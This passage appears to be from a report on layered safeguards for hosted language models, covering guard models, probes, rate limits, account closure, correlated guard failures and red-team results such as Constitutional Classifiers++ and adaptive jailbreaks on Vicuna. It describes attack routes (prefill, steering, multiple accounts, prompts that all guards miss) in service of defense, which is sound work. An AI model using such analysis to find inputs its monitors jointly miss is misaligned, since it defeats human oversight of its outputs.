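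Rate limits cap how many prompts an account can send in a given time. In account-level review, the host looks at a customer's whole history and can warn the customer or slow or close the account. The host can also withhold controls that help an attacker, such as prefill, decoding settings, token probabilities and the choice of steering vector.

### Which layers cover every path

In the attack graph for a hosted model, every route to the goal ends with a harmful reply reaching the attacker. Some safeguards act on all of these routes, while others close only one:

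| Safeguard | Paths it affects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Guard on replies | All, if it covers every app and API | Harmful replies that the guard misses |
| Guard on prompts | All, but unevenly | Prompts that look harmless |
| Limit on attempts | All | Attacks that work within the limit, or from several accounts |
| Account review | All, after a delay | Anything the attacker gets before the review |
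| No prefill | Attacks that supply the reply's opening | Every other prompt attack |
| Fixed decoding settings | Searches over settings | Repeated attempts with altered prompts |
| No choice of steering vector | Attempts to steer the model toward compliance | Weaknesses in the host's own vector |
| Undoing a model perturbation | The extra compliance it caused | Attacks that worked on the original model |

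None of the first four safeguards blocks attacks completely, because each fails some of the time. Withholding prefill completely blocks attacks that use it, but no others. It is still worth doing, because refusals are especially weak under prefill.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports an extreme case of a safeguard that covers only one type of attack. A filter that rejects improbable-looking text blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a computed string of characters, but none of 100 fluent prompts.

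Even when a guard covers every path, a perturbation that doubles the model's compliance still doubles the attacker's chance of success on any single attempt.

### Closing accounts

Limits on attempts change this calculation. Let *q* be the chance that the model complies with an attack prompt and *m* the chance that the guard misses the prompt. Suppose the host closes an account as soon as the guard flags something. The attacker's chance of getting a harmful reply before that happens is:

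q × m / (q × m + 1 − m)

With *m* at 10%, this chance is 1.1% for an original model that complies 10% of the time and 2.2% for a perturbed model that complies 20% of the time. In the earlier example without closures, the chances after 50 attempts were 39% and 64%. Someone with ten accounts has about a 10% or 20% chance, respectively, so the defense depends on how well the host controls who can open an account.

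If the guard instead reads only replies, refused attempts carry no risk of closure, and the chance of success before closure is *m*, or 10%, for both models. The perturbation only brings the outcome sooner.

Closing accounts at the first flag would also shut out innocent customers. If a guard wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary requests, a customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 39% chance of losing their account. Waiting for a third flag lowers that chance to 1.4%, but raises the attacker's chance of success against the perturbed model from 2.2% to 6.4%. These figures assume that false flags occur at random, but they probably cluster on people such as chemists, who would need some way to appeal.

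### When two layers miss the same input

Stacking guards resembles an older idea in software engineering, which was to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions together. Engineers hoped that the versions would rarely fail at the same time. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope can fail even when the teams have no contact with each other. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. Then, for a random input:

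P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one version's failure is a sign that the input is hard, which makes it likelier that the other version fails too. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by two different methods, A and B:

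P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and it can be negative if inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Deliberately different methods could therefore, in theory, fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

For guards, *x* is a harmful exchange and θ is the chance that a guard misses it. Suppose two guards each miss 10% of harmful exchanges. If the covariance is zero, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, get past both. If the guards mostly miss the same exchanges and the covariance is 0.06, 7% get past both. Out of 1,000 harmful exchanges, the first guard misses 100. The second catches 90 of those if the guards are independent, but only 30 if the covariance is 0.06.

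Common-mode failure occurs when several safeguards fail on one input for a shared reason. That reason can simply be that the input is hard, even if the safeguards don't influence each other. Miss rates of about 83% on the hardest tenth of exchanges and about 2% on the rest, for each safeguard, are enough to cause this.

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between versions rather than assume it.

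The formula also treats the mix of inputs as fixed, but an attacker chooses the inputs and will look for ones that both guards miss. A covariance measured on ordinary test prompts may therefore be far too low.

### The cost of a strong guard

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced guard models trained on synthetic examples that follow a written set of rules. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the first version increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. They compare a rebuilt version of that design with three successors. One uses a single guard that reads each reply together with its prompt. Another screens all traffic with a lightweight guard and passes about a tenth of it to a better one. The newest screens traffic with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's activations,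 and sends the 5.5% that the probe flags to a guard model.

Paid testers attacked all four systems with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
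|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply guards | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap guard, then a better one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a guard | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models. Little of the fall in false refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came from the new designs, because the rebuilt version of the old design already had a rate of only 0.073%.

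Testers took 30 hours to find the single flaw in the newest system, or roughly 3,400 attempts at their average pace of about 114 an hour. A host that closed accounts after a few flagged prompts about weapons would probably end such a search early.

Unlike two guards that each check everything, a cascade sends an exchange to the second stage only if the first stage flags it, so a harmful exchange escapes if *either* stage misses it. If the first stage misses 2% and the second independently misses 10%, the cascade misses 11.8%. Hosts therefore set the first stage to flag far more exchanges than are harmful. The newest system partly makes up for this by combining the probe's score with the guard's for every exchange that reaches the second stage.

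That combination works well because the probe and the guard make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, their scores were less correlated than those of two guard models, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the pair stopped more attacks than the two guards did. The researchers chose each pair's weights using the test data, which somewhat inflates every pair's results, but the probe and guard did almost as well with equal weights.

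No tester got detailed answers to all eight questions from the newest system, but experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that preceded it, after substantial effort. Other researchers have defeated layered pipelines, which is another reason to doubt the perfect record of the guard that Kumar and colleagues tested.

### Measured overlap between layers

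Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly measured how often guards miss the same action that should be blocked. The guards decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which a guard should block.

| Pair of guards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
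| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The covariance for the two judges is about 0.04. Adding the second judge halved the number of misses, but would have cut it by about nine tenths if the two judges had been independent. Using judges from different companies added little. The fixed rules, which search for patterns in the text of an action, were close to independent, though the sample was too small to establish this.

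Independence alone doesn't make a layer useful. The rules missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions they weren't written for. A package of extra rules cut the rule layer's overall misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, because the judges already caught the easy cases the new rules covered.

Yang also found that referrals to human review can distort a judge's miss rate. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. A host that counts referrals as caught needs enough staff to review them.

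Nobody adapted an attack to the guards in that experiment. Alotaibi and Ahmed adapted one to seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a weakly safety-trained model from 2023. Six of the safeguards were an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes, two text filters and a system prompt that encourages refusal. The seventh queried the model with several altered copies of each prompt and took a vote. The attack recombined stock sentences and kept the combinations that worked best.

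| Safeguards | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
| The other six | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Together, the six safeguards without the guard model allowed more attacks to succeed than the 47% expected from their separate results. On Llama 2, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with an expected 1.3%. Adding all six to the guard model made no detectable difference to attack success on Vicuna, but more than tripled the refusals of harmless requests. Those requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so refusal rates for everyday traffic would be much lower.

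The predictions failed partly because the safeguards change one another's inputs. The full set refused 23 harmless requests that no safeguard refused by itself. Testing each safeguard separately can't reveal refusals or failures that occur only in combination.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts. It made only a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. Without safeguards, it succeeded on 22% of requests. The guard model, which had stopped nearly everything in the first test, only lowered that to 19%.

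They also asked why safeguards fail on the same requests. Failures of different safeguards, excluding the guard model, had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. But two runs of the attack with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and differences in difficulty between requests accounted for 71% of the association. This is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. The correlations can't be used directly in the formula for joint failure, however, because the attacker wrote separate prompts for each safeguard and the formula applies only when both safeguards receive the same prompt.

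### Hardening each channel first

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, studied a related problem in multimodal agents, which read screenshots and web pages and act on them. Their gate allows an action only if separate checks support it. One check reads the page's code, another the visible text, and a third the description that screen readers use. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all of them wrongly approve an action is at most the product of their error rates. With three or more checks, this bound requires full independence, but the paper assumes only pairwise independence.

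The researchers attacked pairs of channels at once. With two unhardened channels, the attack fooled each one every time, and the gate approved all 100 unsafe actions. After hardening, it approved none of 300. Multiplying the rates at which the two channels were fooled gives the correct result in both cases (1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0). Requiring two weak checks to agree gave no protection until each was hard to fool.

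The experiment provides little evidence about whether the checks fail independently, because a check that always fails or never fails can't covary with another. Zero approvals in 300 is also compatible with a true approval rate of up to about 1%.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues combined the gate with safety instructions in the prompt. The instructions blocked nothing that the gate had missed, and the share of harmless tasks that succeeded fell from 100% to 95.9%. The researchers assumed that the gate's evidence was correct, so the gate made no mistakes for the instructions to catch. A fairer test of the instructions would have included some incorrect evidence.

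### Guards that resemble the model

The easiest way to build a guard is to adapt a model the host already has, perhaps a smaller relative of the model being protected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research showing that more capable models made more correlated errors, and that models acting as judges favored models similar to themselves. That research concerns general errors and judging, so it is indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Yang's results suggest that buying a guard from another company may not solve the problem either. A different kind of check, such as fixed rules or a probe, looks more promising.

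A host that quantizes its chat model to save money will be tempted to quantize the guard too. Suppose quantizing the chat model raises its compliance with an attack from 10% to 20%, and quantizing the guard raises its miss rate from 10% to 20%. The attacker's success rate then rises from 1% to 4%, even if the two still fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same prompts, it could reach 20%.

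The two copies won't necessarily weaken together. Kaya found that the effect of rounding depended on the pattern of errors, and two models with different weights have different patterns. The risk is greater if the same model writes the reply and then checks it under a second prompt, because the same rounding errors affect both the refusal and the check.

A probe's performance also depends on the model it protects. The text filters in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment blocked the same share of prompts for every model because they don't use the model. One type of probe blocked none of the fluent attack prompts on Vicuna and 49% on Llama 2, even though the researchers had trained a new probe for each model. Steering changes the activations that a probe reads, and Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector moved many harmful requests toward the harmless side of their plot. A host that steers, fine-tunes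 or quantizes a model should therefore retest its probe and may need to retrain it. These changes don't affect an outside guard that reads only prompts, but a guard that reads replies could make more mistakes if their style or format changes.

### Do layers create false confidence?

People usually argue for layering safeguards because no single one is good enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this argument for AI safety in general and compares the field with nuclear power, where operators try to prevent emergencies but also plan for them.

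Critics worry about how people use this arithmetic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If three guards each miss 10% of harmful exchanges, multiplying their miss rates suggests that together they let through one in a thousand. With the hard and easy exchanges in the earlier example, they would let through about 58 in a thousand. A host that believed the first figure might decide it no longer needed to test each quantized or steered copy of its model.

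Layers that tend to fail together can still be worth having, even though their miss rates can't simply be multiplied. Cutting misses from 10% to 7% removes almost a third of them, and Yang's second judge removed half. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, systems that took a majority vote among three versions of a program were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, despite the shared failures. But some of those systems were less reliable than the best single versions, so an average gain doesn't show that a particular set of layers will help.

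A host can avoid most of the false confidence by testing the whole system against several kinds of attack and relying on the measured success rate. For each layer, it should count the harmful exchanges that only that layer catches and the harmless ones that only that layer refuses. Some layers will refuse too many harmless exchanges to justify the harmful ones they catch. The host should also repeat the attacks with the guards switched off, because a good guard can hide a large drop in the model's refusals until someone gets past it.
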